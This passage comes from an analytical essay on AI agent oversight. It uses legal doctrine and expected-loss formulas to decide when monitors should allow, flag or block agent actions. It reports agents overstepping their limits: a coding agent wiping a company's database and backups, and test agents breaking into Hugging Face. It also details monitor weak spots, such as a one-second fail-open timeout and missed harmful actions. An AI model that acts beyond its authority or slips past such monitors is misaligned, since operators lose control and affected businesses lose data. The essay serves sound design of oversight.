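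Some lower courts had refused to excuse the police in such cases. But the Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that police lose the excuse only if they created the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, or by threatening to violate it. Knocking on a door is legal, so it doesn't remove the excuse. Justice Ginsburg dissented, objecting that officers with ample time to get a warrant could now knock, listen and break in instead.

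The Court had only assumed a real emergency in the apartment. In *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011), the Congressional Research Service suggested that courts worried about abuse might now set a stricter standard for what counts as an emergency. Kentucky's supreme court did much the same when it got the case back, ruling in 2012 that the prosecution hadn't proved an emergency.

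### Seven days to ask the court

American intelligence law has a more organized procedure for acting before approval. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap first. The government must tell one of the court's judges at the time and file a full application as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. Congress originally set the limit at twenty-four hours, then extended it to seventy-two hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

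In an emergency, the government can start a wiretap before getting a court order if the Attorney General finds that there isn't time to get one and that the facts meet the usual standard for issuing it. If the judge later refuses the application, the wiretap must stop. The government then generally can't disclose what it learned or use it as evidence, except for information about a threat of death or serious injury.

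A warrantless search of a home gets no such automatic review, so one that finds nothing may never reach a judge. The wiretap rule requires an application even if the wiretap produced nothing. Officials must also tell the judge when the wiretap begins, which partly addresses Stuntz's worry about reasons that change afterwards.

The two systems also differ in who declares the emergency. A police officer at the door decides alone, while a wiretap needs the approval of one of the most senior officials in the government. The wiretap rule seems the better model for AI agents. An officer who breaks down a door for no good reason may lose the evidence, face discipline and remember the experience. The experiments with simulated towns cast doubt on whether a similar threat would reliably restrain an agent, and an overeager agent might treat too many situations as emergencies.

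### An urgent fix while the reviewer is asleep

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's website, and the shop requires a person to approve every change to the live site. At two in the morning, the maker of the shop's payment software announces that attackers are exploiting a serious flaw and releases a fix. The only reviewer is asleep and won't answer until eight.

Say that the chance of a break-in is 5 percent in each hour without the fix. Over six hours, that comes to

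1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

If a break-in would cost $200,000, waiting has an expected cost of about $53,000. The fix might have a 2 percent chance of breaking the checkout page, which would cost the shop $3,000 in sales before the agent could restore the old version. The expected cost of installing the fix is therefore $60. The agent should install it even if these guesses are wrong by a factor of ten.

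The shop could write a rule for such cases in advance, modeled on the wiretap law. The rule would let the agent install a fix without approval if the software's maker has rated the flaw as critical, the reviewer hasn't answered a call, and the shop can restore the previous version. Because the maker sets the rating, the agent couldn't declare the emergency itself. The agent would send the reviewer its reasons before acting, and the reviewer would examine the change in the morning and could reverse it.

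The fix must also be one that the reviewer would normally approve. An agent that takes the opportunity to redesign the checkout page has done more than the emergency justifies, even if the new page is better.

Under the narrow limit in *Kentucky v. King*, the agent could not use the emergency as an excuse if it had created it by breaking a rule, such as by switching off a firewall without permission and exposing the payment system earlier. But suppose the software's maker had released the fix at three in the afternoon, and the agent left it in a queue until the reviewer had gone home. The agent broke no rule, so under the majority's approach it could still act alone. Ginsburg's objection is more persuasive here, because the agent had ample time to ask.

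The shop should still let the agent install the fix, because blocking it to punish the agent for the missed afternoon request would leave the flaw open until eight. The missed request is a separate fault, which the operator can correct by changing the agent's instructions.

An emergency action that nobody can undo needs more caution. Suppose attackers have already broken in, and the agent is about to wipe the server to get rid of them. A reviewer who disagrees in the morning can't restore the lost evidence of what the attackers took. Disconnecting the server would also stop them from taking more, and it would let a person decide later whether to wipe it.

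## How do the costs of the two errors set the threshold for blocking?

The online shop couldn't know whether attackers would come before morning, so it made sense to compare the average loss from each choice. American judges face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the trial. The judge has heard only part of the evidence, and either ruling may hurt the side that eventually wins.

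### The law's formula

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges should choose whichever ruling has the smaller expected loss, counting only losses that the final judgment could not repair. Linda Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987) reproduces his main example. A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare, which would let him buy food in bulk worth $32 a month to him. The trial is five months away, so wrongly denying him the money until then would cost him $160, and wrongly paying him would cost the welfare agency $100. Neither could recover the loss later, because the man could not repay the agency and the law protects the agency from claims for past months.

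Suppose the judge thinks the man has a 40 percent chance of winning. Refusing the injunction then has an expected cost of 0.4 × $160 = $64, and granting it has an expected cost of 0.6 × $100 = $60. The judge should grant it, even though the man will probably lose his case.

Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Hospital Products made surgical staplers. It dropped its American distributor the day after the distributor had confirmed that their contract was renewed, and a trial judge ordered it to respect the contract until the trial. Posner's court upheld the order. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction, he wrote, only if

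P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. When the two harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning.

The distributor had unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, which its dealers might refuse to buy. Normally it could have sued for the loss afterwards, but the harm could be irreparable because Hospital Products was close to bankruptcy and might have been unable to pay. Hospital Products was better protected against a wrong order, because the distributor had to post a $5 million bond to cover the damage.

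Posner's colleague Luther Swygert dissented, pointing out that Posner never put numbers into his own formula and doubting that anyone could. Courts already had a four-part test that covered the same considerations, so Swygert asked "why bother?" if the formula added nothing. He expected lawyers to "dust off their calculators" and present guesses as measurements. Silberman (1987), in *Injunctions by the Numbers*, agreed that the formula did not make the standard clearer, and suspected that its real effect was to let appeals courts second-guess trial judges. Posner had said that he only wanted to show how the traditional factors fit together. Leubsdorf, too, had conceded that judges could rarely fill in hard figures.

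Mullenix disputed the welfare example. She would leave out the extra $12 a month because the man could not resell $20 worth of bulk food for $32. Both sides then have $100 at stake, the expected costs become $40 and $60, and the judge should refuse. She is probably wrong about the $12, since a man who pays more for his food is worse off even if he can't resell it. But she shows that one debatable estimate can reverse the answer.

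These objections are weaker against a monitor. A judge rules on a contract dispute once, while a monitor checks thousands of similar actions, so its operator can test its probabilities against what happens. If the monitor gives each action in a group a 3 percent chance of being harmful, about three in a hundred should turn out to be. The costs are harder to estimate, but the operator can write them down before any case comes up. *The Law of Vibes* (Cogdill, 2024) argues that the injunction standard should limit the effect of judges' biases, and fixing the costs in advance is one way to limit the effect of bias on a monitor's decisions.

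Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, makes a different objection, that a wrong ruling can also give somebody a lasting gain. If a court mistakenly lets a company go on using another firm's patent, the patent holder loses sales and the company has less reason to invent something of its own. Lichtman therefore adds each side's undeserved benefit, B, to the formula:

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

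Failing to block a harmful action can encourage further attempts, which for AI agents matters mostly when someone is trying to steal. If a planted instruction makes an agent pay a fraudster $1,000, the business loses $1,000 and the fraudster has a reason to try again. An operator can count the expected loss from further attempts as part of the harm.

### Adding a third choice

A monitor can also flag an action for later audit, so the formula needs another option. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the harm it would do, ρ the recoverable share of that harm, C the cost of a false block and A the cost of an audit.

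| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow | pH |
| Flag | A + p(1 − ρ)H |
| Block | (1 − p)C |

If the monitor allows the action, the whole harm occurs with probability p. Flagging always requires an audit, but the audit recovers a share ρ of any harm. Blocking causes a loss only if the action would have been harmless, which has probability 1 − p.

With only the first and last rows, blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which is Posner's formula with different letters. Solving for p gives

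p > C / (C + H)

Flagging is better than allowing when A + p(1 − ρ)H < pH. Subtracting p(1 − ρ)H from both sides leaves A < pρH, so

p > A / (ρH)

In words, an audit is worth its cost when it can expect to recover more than that cost. Blocking is better than flagging when (1 − p)C < A + p(1 − ρ)H. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > (C − A) / (C + (1 − ρ)H)

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

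- The monitor's estimate of p is right on average.
- Blocking a harmful action costs nothing.
- The auditor looks at every flagged action and recognizes the harmful ones.
- Without a flag, nobody recovers anything. If people would notice some of the harm anyway, ρ should include only what the audit adds.
- A 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100.
- The recoverable share is fixed, although in reality it usually falls the longer the audit takes.

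Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder from a company's shared drive. A wrong deletion would cost $10,000, a false block $20 and an audit $5. The drive keeps deleted files for a while, so an audit could undo 95 percent of the harm.

If the chance of a wrong deletion is 1 percent, allowing it has an expected loss of $100. Flagging it has an expected loss of $10: $5 for the audit and $5 for the harm that the audit can't undo. Blocking it has an expected loss of $19.80. The monitor should therefore flag the deletion.

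If the drive erases files permanently, flagging the same deletion has an expected loss of $105, because the company pays for an audit that recovers nothing. Blocking still has an expected loss of $19.80 and is now clearly the best choice, although the command and the chance of a mistake are the same.

The thresholds for other recoverable shares, with the same costs, are:

| Recoverable share ρ | Flag from p of about | Block from p of about |
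|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 75% |

The threshold for flagging hardly changes in the lower rows, while the threshold for blocking rises steeply as the recoverable share approaches 1. Making actions easier to undo can therefore make many blocks unnecessary, even if the monitor does not improve.

Flagging is the best choice for some values of p only if its threshold is below the one for blocking. Rearranging the two conditions gives

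ρ > A/C + A/H

In this example, that is just over 25 percent. When the harm is large, the second term is tiny, so the recoverable share must exceed roughly the cost of an audit divided by the cost of a false block. If an audit costs more than a false block, flagging is never the best choice. This can easily happen when a person does the audit, since five minutes of an employee's time may cost more than making an agent try again. Flagging would be useful more often if audits were cheaper, for example if software did them and passed only unusual cases to a person.

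Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper*, a November 2026 post promoting one of the company's models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to refund $45 for a damaged item and the agent proposes to refund $450. The model estimates, among other things, how likely it is that the action is within the task, that it is destructive, and that planted instructions caused it. Ordinary code then compares these probabilities with fixed thresholds and allows the action, asks a person, or blocks it.

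The middle outcome here is a hold, which takes a person's time and delays the action but can prevent all of the harm. Under the formula, the thresholds should also depend on what is at stake. A 1 percent chance of error may be fine for a refund that the shop can correct tomorrow but far too high for permanently deleting a customer database.

### When harmful actions are rare

Even if a monitor blocks only a small share of harmless actions, most of the actions it blocks can still be harmless, because almost all the actions it checks are. Anthropic published figures in March 2026 from which the size of this effect can be calculated.

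Claude Code's monitor has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it would block an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Because the second stage checks only the actions that the first would block, it can reverse false blocks but can't catch harmful actions that the first stage allowed, and it can add misses by allowing harmful actions that the first would have blocked.

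| | False blocks | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false-block rates come from 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. The real cases are 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and the synthetic cases are 1,000 generated attempts to send private data outside the company.

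Anthropic doesn't give a base rate, but if 10 of every 10,000 checked actions were harmful, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 849 of the 9,990 harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the 10 harmful ones. With both stages, there would be about 40 false blocks and 1.7 misses. The second stage therefore prevents about 809 false blocks but adds roughly one miss, which is worthwhile unless a miss is over 780 times as bad as a false block.

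In the shared drive example, a miss costs $10,000 and a false block costs $20, a ratio of 500. The second stage is worth using at that ratio because it saves about $16,200 in false blocks and adds about $10,400 in harm. This result depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the second stage would be worth using only if a miss cost less than about 77 times as much as a false block. If just one were harmful, the limit would be about 7,800 times.

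With both stages, about 17 percent of the blocked actions would be harmful at a base rate of 10 in 10,000. That is well above the 2.9 percent at which blocking is worthwhile for files that are 95 percent recoverable, but users would see about five false blocks for every correct one and might conclude that the monitor is useless. With the first stage alone, about 1 percent of the blocked actions would be harmful, which is enough to justify a flag but not a block.

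This suggests that the first stage could also select actions for audit, a use Anthropic doesn't describe. Under these assumptions, the second stage would release about 810 actions that the first stage would have blocked, and about one of them would be harmful. That 0.13 percent chance of harm is too low to justify blocking an action but above the 0.05 percent at which flagging pays for itself. Auditing all 810 would cost about $4,050 and recover about $9,900, though the audits would waste money if the harm were permanent.

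The harm from a false block can also grow during a task. Anthropic reports that a false block usually leads to just one retry. If a retry costs 20 cents, the 809 false blocks cost only about $160, and using the first stage alone would be justified if a miss cost at least $156. But Claude Code stops the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, then asks the user what to do, or ends the job if nobody is there, which could waste hours. With only the first stage, an agent would reach twenty false blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

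The 17 percent miss rate is also based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may well do better.

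In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the monitor's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

Anthropic considers the monitor a large improvement over running the agent without any checks, but possibly worse than having the user carefully approve each action.

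### When intervening costs more than it saves

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) compared using robot monitors with never intervening. They simulated robot arms moving objects, saved the state of the simulation at many points, and replayed attempts from those points with different responses. They also calculated what would happen if every alarm stopped the robot and started a new attempt. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and set the cost of the robot's time so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1.

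On the two main sets of tests, no monitor showed a lower cost than never intervening. One simple monitor raised an alarm when a robot arm had hardly moved for a while. About 14 percent of one robot's attempts failed, and the monitor caught 88 percent of those failures, but it also stopped 7.25 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. Using it raised the cost of each completed task by 0.08 resets, from about 0.30.

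The reason is that catching a failure saved very little. By the time the alarm came, the robot had already wasted more than half of its time limit, so stopping it saved only about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have finished. The highest rate of false alarms at which a monitor breaks even is

f* = (b / (1 − b)) × d × S / L

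where b is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, S the saving from each catch and L the loss from each false alarm. For this monitor, f* is about 1 percent. Even a perfect detector that recognized every failure at the very start could afford only 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

Adjusting the monitors to minimize cost didn't help much. In five of eight setups, the monitor never raised an alarm in the final test when set to the best threshold. A gentler response, in which the robot paused, backed off and continued, reduced the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but it still did not make any monitor clearly better than doing nothing. Monitors were more useful when failures were common. One monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests with deliberately weakened robots, with the largest reduction where 34 percent of attempts failed.

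All the failures in this study were attempts that ran out of time, and nothing broke. With the costs from the shared drive and no way to recover the files, the same formula gives a very different answer. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches 83 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did, blocking breaks even at a false-block rate of about 42 percent. The robot result is therefore a poor guide to permanent deletions, but a much better one to agents that usually fail by wasting time, such as one that keeps trying to fix the same bug. Stopping such an agent when it is stuck saves a little computing, while stopping it by mistake may throw away an hour of good work.

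A monitor can also be too reluctant to intervene. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used past runs of a coding agent to map which kinds of step tend to follow which others. They measured how much each new run looped through the same kinds of step. With a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 percent of the failing runs. With a looser one, it caught 85.2 percent, and 86.4 percent of its alarms were correct. Cho and colleagues consider the strict setting suitable for automatic interventions, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a person.

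That division makes sense, but the looser setting's results look better than they are because about 84 percent of these runs failed. An alarm on every run would have been right just as often. The published figures imply that the looser setting raised alarms on roughly seven in ten successful runs. If only one run in ten failed, about 12 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The strict setting, by contrast, misses most harmful actions. Suppose a monitor on the shared drive blocked only when harm was practically certain, and caught 11.3 percent of harmful deletions with no false blocks. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful and the files were unrecoverable, its misses would cost about $89,000. With the error rates of Anthropic's two stages, a monitor's errors would cost about $17,800, of which only $800 would come from false blocks. A company that aims for no false blocks implicitly assumes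 that they are extremely expensive. The absence of false alarms is also uncertain, because the test included only about 60 successful runs, and a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of a few percent could easily have raised none.

### Uncertain numbers

Operators will rarely know any of these quantities exactly. For a single decision, uncertainty about p makes little difference, because each expected loss changes in proportion to p. If a 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of harm seem equally likely, the operator can use the average, about 5 percent. Averaging doesn't correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low, for example because a kind of work is new to the monitor.

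Finding such errors takes a lot of auditing. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an operator has to review about 10,000 randomly chosen actions to find ten harmful ones, which costs $50,000 at $5 per review. It is cheaper to audit suspicious actions more often than ordinary ones and correct for the uneven sampling in the calculation, though rare harms in actions that look ordinary will still be hard to measure.

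A wrong estimate of the recoverable share can matter more. In the shared-drive example, the threshold for blocking is about 1.5 percent if 90 percent of the harm is recoverable, and 12.5 percent if 99 percent is. If an operator overestimates how much the backups can restore, the threshold will be too high and the monitor will flag many deletions it should have blocked. This mistake is easy to discover by deleting a few test files and trying to restore them.

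### Harm on a very different scale

The formula gives impractically low thresholds when the possible harm is enormous. If an action could cause a permanent loss of $1 billion and a false block costs $20, blocking has the lower expected cost once the chance of harm exceeds about one in 50 million. No monitor can reliably tell that probability from zero, so an operator who followed the formula strictly would have to block almost every action that could conceivably lead to such a loss.

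Judge Warren's argument about the hydrogen bomb article had the same weakness. For actions that could do harm on this scale, a fixed rule is probably better than a calculation that depends on a number nobody knows. A power company might forbid its agents to change a substation's settings without an engineer's approval, even when a particular change looks safe. The company would still have to decide which actions need approval, and it could do so by asking whether an action could credibly lead to such harm.

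Losses well below $1 billion can also matter more than their dollar value. Posner recognized that people dislike risk, which is why they buy insurance, but he thought this added only a little to the harm when damages were hard to measure. He took the danger of bankruptcy more seriously. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Swygert objected that no bond could measure the value of a destroyed company. A small business could survive a hundred losses of $1,000 spread over several years but not a single loss of $100,000. When one wrong action could put the business out of business, it should block actions at a lower probability than the formula gives.

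### Actions that belong together

Judging every action separately can make a large loss look small. Suppose an agent tidying a photographer's archive deletes 500 pictures one at a time. Each picture is worth $20 and can't be restored, and a false block also costs $20. The monitor should then block a single deletion only if it is more likely than not to be a mistake. But the whole batch is worth $10,000, so a monitor that judged it as one action should block it if the probability of a mistake is above about 0.2 percent.

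The second calculation is right here because all 500 deletions depend on the same reading of the photographer's request. If the agent has misunderstood it, it will probably delete all the pictures. Anthropic's monitor deals with part of this problem by treating chained commands as a single action. Deletions spread over an hour require a further measure, such as a running total of what the agent has deleted during the task.

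### What an audit teaches

The formula includes only the harm that an audit can undo, but an audit also produces information. A reviewer who finds that a flagged deletion was fine can better judge the next deletion of the same kind. If this information is worth $2 per audit, the effective cost of an audit falls from $5 to $3. For files that are 95 percent recoverable, the probability of harm at which flagging becomes worthwhile then falls from 0.05 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the probability at which blocking becomes better than flagging rises from 2.9 percent to 3.3 percent.

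Brooks (2023) similarly argues that a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction should consider both who is likely to win and the option value of each ruling, meaning how much it helps to keep later choices open, because the court will get to reconsider its decision. This favors blocking a permanent deletion, because the agent can still delete the files later, but nobody can recover them once they are deleted.

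When the files are recoverable, the same reasoning can favor letting the deletion run, because the operator can still restore them and also learns whether the deletion was a mistake. An operator that suspects its monitor is too strict could therefore take a small random sample of the recoverable actions the monitor would normally block, let them run, and audit every one. The audits would give a direct estimate of how many of those blocks are mistaken.

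## What does delay cost, before the act and after it?

The formula for blocking accounts for false blocks and harm, but not for the time decisions take. A check before an action makes the agent wait even when the action is harmless and the monitor judges it correctly. A later audit avoids this wait, but any harm can grow until someone reviews the action.

### Waiting for permission

American courts can treat a delay to speech as an injury even if the speech is eventually allowed. They often quote a sentence from *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about political firings. Richard Elrod, a Democrat, replaced a Republican as sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, in 1970, and his office fired several employees because they lacked the Democratic Party's backing. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which required them to show a harm that winning the case later wouldn't repair. Justice Brennan wrote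 that the loss of First Amendment freedoms, "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". Only two other justices joined his opinion, but later courts have relied on the sentence when an order briefly delayed speech.

Former US intelligence staff can wait much longer. As a condition of the job, they agree to submit writing about their work for review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book revealed nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over his earnings from the book because he had skipped the review.

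Five former officials challenged the review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). Melvin Goodman complained that the CIA had taken eleven months to review a book, and Mark Fallon said he had waited more than seven months for the Defense Department. The appeals court that heard the case had said in 1972, in *United States v. Marchetti*, that the CIA should answer within thirty days, but in 2021 it upheld the system as a reasonable way to protect secrets. Authors can't publish while they wait for an answer, so a slow review does the agency little harm.

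An automated monitor delays an action by seconds, and most of the actions aren't speech. Sending a user's email half a minute late is unlikely to cause irreparable injury. But a monitor can delay actions thousands of times a day, and a few actions, such as accepting a price that is valid for twenty seconds, are worthless if they come late.

### How long does a monitor take?

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) timed two kinds of monitor on simulated office and engineering tasks. In each task, a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether the agent was allowed to take an important action.

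One monitor was a second AI model that reasoned about the task history and the agent's reasoning before giving a verdict. This took 33 seconds, and one check in ten took 55 seconds or more. The agents themselves took 5.8, 8.8 or 30 seconds per turn, depending on the model. An agent could therefore wait much longer for permission than it had taken to choose the action.

The other monitor used the agent's internal state, the numbers the model computes anyway as it works. It took a weighted sum of some of these numbers to score how likely it was that the agent was about to do something unauthorized. Scoring an action this way took 32 to 97 milliseconds.

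The fast check was about as accurate as the slow one once the agent had written its plan. Given one unauthorized action and one acceptable one from the same kind of task, each check gave the unauthorized action the higher score about 94 percent of the time. The fast check's main drawback is that it needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting the model from its developer usually doesn't have.

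Over 10,000 actions, the difference in speed adds up:

| Check | Actions checked | Time per check | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor on every action | 10,000 | 33 seconds | 92 hours |
| Reasoning monitor on selected actions | 720 | 33 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Internal-state check on every action | 10,000 | 0.097 seconds | 16 minutes |

The middle row applies if fixed rules allow the other 9,280 actions without a noticeable delay. This is realistic for simple rules. For example, the gate that Nian and colleagues built added about 8 milliseconds to each action.

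If 100 agents share the work equally, the 92 hours of delay comes to about 55 minutes each. The slow monitor would increase the time a single agent needs for 10,000 actions from 16 hours to 108 if the agent takes 5.8 seconds per turn, and from 83 hours to 175 if it takes 30 seconds. The same monitor therefore slows a fast agent proportionally much more.

Fayyazi and colleagues suggest running the fast check on every action and sending only the ones it flags to a slower check. The time saved depends on how often the fast check flags an action. In a separate test with planted instructions, it flagged 2.8 percent of one model's actions and 16 percent of another's. At those rates, the total wait for 10,000 actions would be about 2.8 hours for the first model and 15 hours for the second.

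Besides delaying the agent, monitors use computing power. Running 24 of the slow checks together cuts the chip time per check to about 3.2 seconds, but each agent still has to wait for its own verdict. Even at its most efficient, the reasoning monitor used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's turn.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates a much smaller overhead for the company's internal monitoring, roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the models it monitors. Small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power.

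If a slow check uses four times as much compute as the agent's turn and the detectors use none, a 20 percent overhead covers a slow check on one turn in twenty. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. A spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The overhead for a customer's agent might therefore be quite different.

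### How much harm happens before the audit?

The recoverable share of the harm, ρ, usually falls as time passes. Suppose a shop's agent misreads a rule and wrongly refunds $40 every three minutes, and the shop can't get the money back. Without an audit, the shop would notice only after a full day, when it had lost $19,200. If we treat the day's refunds as one action, about 98 percent of the harm is recoverable after half an hour, because an audit then limits the loss to $400. After twelve hours, only half is recoverable.

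ρ can also drop suddenly, for example when a storage service erases deleted files for good after a month, or when the wrong person opens a private email.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. AI News reports that the monitor rated each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended and alerted staff to possible problems. OpenAI hoped to review interactions in near real time and eventually to block actions.

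OpenAI aims for its August system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour after it is first detected.

Some mistakes do their damage in far less than an hour. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

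In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that a single command to the hosting company, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and that Railway asked for no confirmation.

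A 30-minute review takes 200 times as long as that deletion did, so it could only have helped with the recovery. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive then got involved and helped restore data within an hour, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). More of the data was recoverable than Crane had first thought, but restoring it could not undo the harm that the outage had already done to the car rental companies.

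A 33-second check before the command would have taken longer than the deletion. It would still have been worth the delay if it had caught the mistake, because 30 hours is about 3,300 times as long.

A half-hour delay still leaves time to stop harm that develops slowly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wasn't running that monitoring on the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

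OpenAI made this estimate about its own system in hindsight, so it may be somewhat generous. But if the warning would have come a day ahead, cutting the review from 30 minutes to one would have made little difference, far less than running the monitor at all.

### Undo and damage limits

Operators can often raise ρ more easily than they can speed up their reviewers. In *GoEX* (2024), Shishir Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. They therefore proposed a system that runs actions suggested by language models and gives the user a way to reverse them.

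How to undo an action depends on its type. A database can keep a change provisional until the user accepts it, and version control can restore an earlier copy of a file. For a request to an outside service, GoEX looked for a second request that would undo the first, such as deleting a calendar entry the agent had just created.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone. For these, Patil and colleagues limited the damage in advance by restricting what the agent could reach. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but undoing actions and limiting damage in advance both still apply. They matter more with faster agents, which can do more before anyone looks.

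After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its system to delay deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. This is a form of undo and, unlike a hold, it can let the agent keep working while the data stays recoverable for a while. The customer pays for some extra storage and may still have an outage until someone notices the deletion, but is much less likely to lose the records for good.

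A limit on damage works even if nobody can undo the action. Suppose the shop in the refund example lets its agent refund no more than $200 an hour without approval. The largest loss before an audit is then roughly

limit per hour × hours until the audit

and an audit after twelve hours finds a loss of $2,400 where it would have found $9,600. The limit has its own cost, because the shop may have to recall a faulty product one day and owe sixty customers a refund at once. Most of those refunds would then have to wait for a person.

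PocketOS's agent had found an access key that worked on both the test and live systems. A test-only key would have been a simpler way to protect the live database, and it wouldn't have delayed any legitimate test work. Storing the backups elsewhere would have raised ρ even if the agent had still deleted the database.

### When the monitor does not answer

A monitor may not give a verdict in time because it is overloaded or has lost its connection. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the system then fails open and lets the action run, or fails closed and stops it. Designers of electric locks face the same choice. If the power fails, a fire exit should unlock so that people can get out, but a bank vault should stay locked.

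In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a business can connect an outside security system that checks actions before they run. Microsoft says Copilot Studio sends this system the user's request, the chat history and details of the planned actions, then waits one second for a response. If none arrives in time, "the agent assumes approval" and goes ahead. Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes the same one-second limit for Defender, Microsoft's own security product.

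A reasoning monitor that takes 33 seconds would miss this deadline every time, and every action would run as if the monitor had approved it. The internal-state check is fast enough, but Copilot Studio doesn't send out the model's internal state. An outside security supplier would therefore need fixed rules or a small, quick model. A slower monitor could still run behind these and flag actions it was too late to block.

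Failing open, or letting actions proceed when the monitor is down, can be the cheaper default. Suppose a monitor is down for ten minutes, and a company's agents propose 500 actions in that time. Fifty are permanent deletions, each with a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm, and the rest are harmless. Wrongly stopping an action costs $20.

| When the monitor is down | Expected loss |
|---|---|
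| Stop everything | $9,990 |
| Let everything run | $5,000 |
| Stop only the deletions | $990 |

Letting everything run is better than stopping everything, but it is best for the company to choose a default for each kind of action. A single default for a whole product, such as the one Microsoft describes, is convenient but probably wrong for some actions. The company should also flag whatever ran during the outage for later review.

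Under OpenAI's August procedure, an activity that triggers a serious alert continues while staff investigate, and they are supposed to pause it if they have no clear answer within half an hour. Former intelligence officers, by contrast, may not publish a book until it has been approved. OpenAI has a reason to investigate quickly, because it loses valuable computing time when a pause turns out to be unnecessary, while the CIA loses almost nothing when a manuscript waits for review.

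### Which delay is cheaper?

An operator can run the same monitor before each action and block, or run it afterward and send its alerts to an auditor. In this example, one of 1,000 actions on the shared drive is harmful, and the monitor performs as Anthropic reported for its two-stage system, catching 83 percent of harmful actions and stopping 0.4 percent of harmless ones. A false block costs $20, an audit costs $5, and a wrong deletion costs $10,000.

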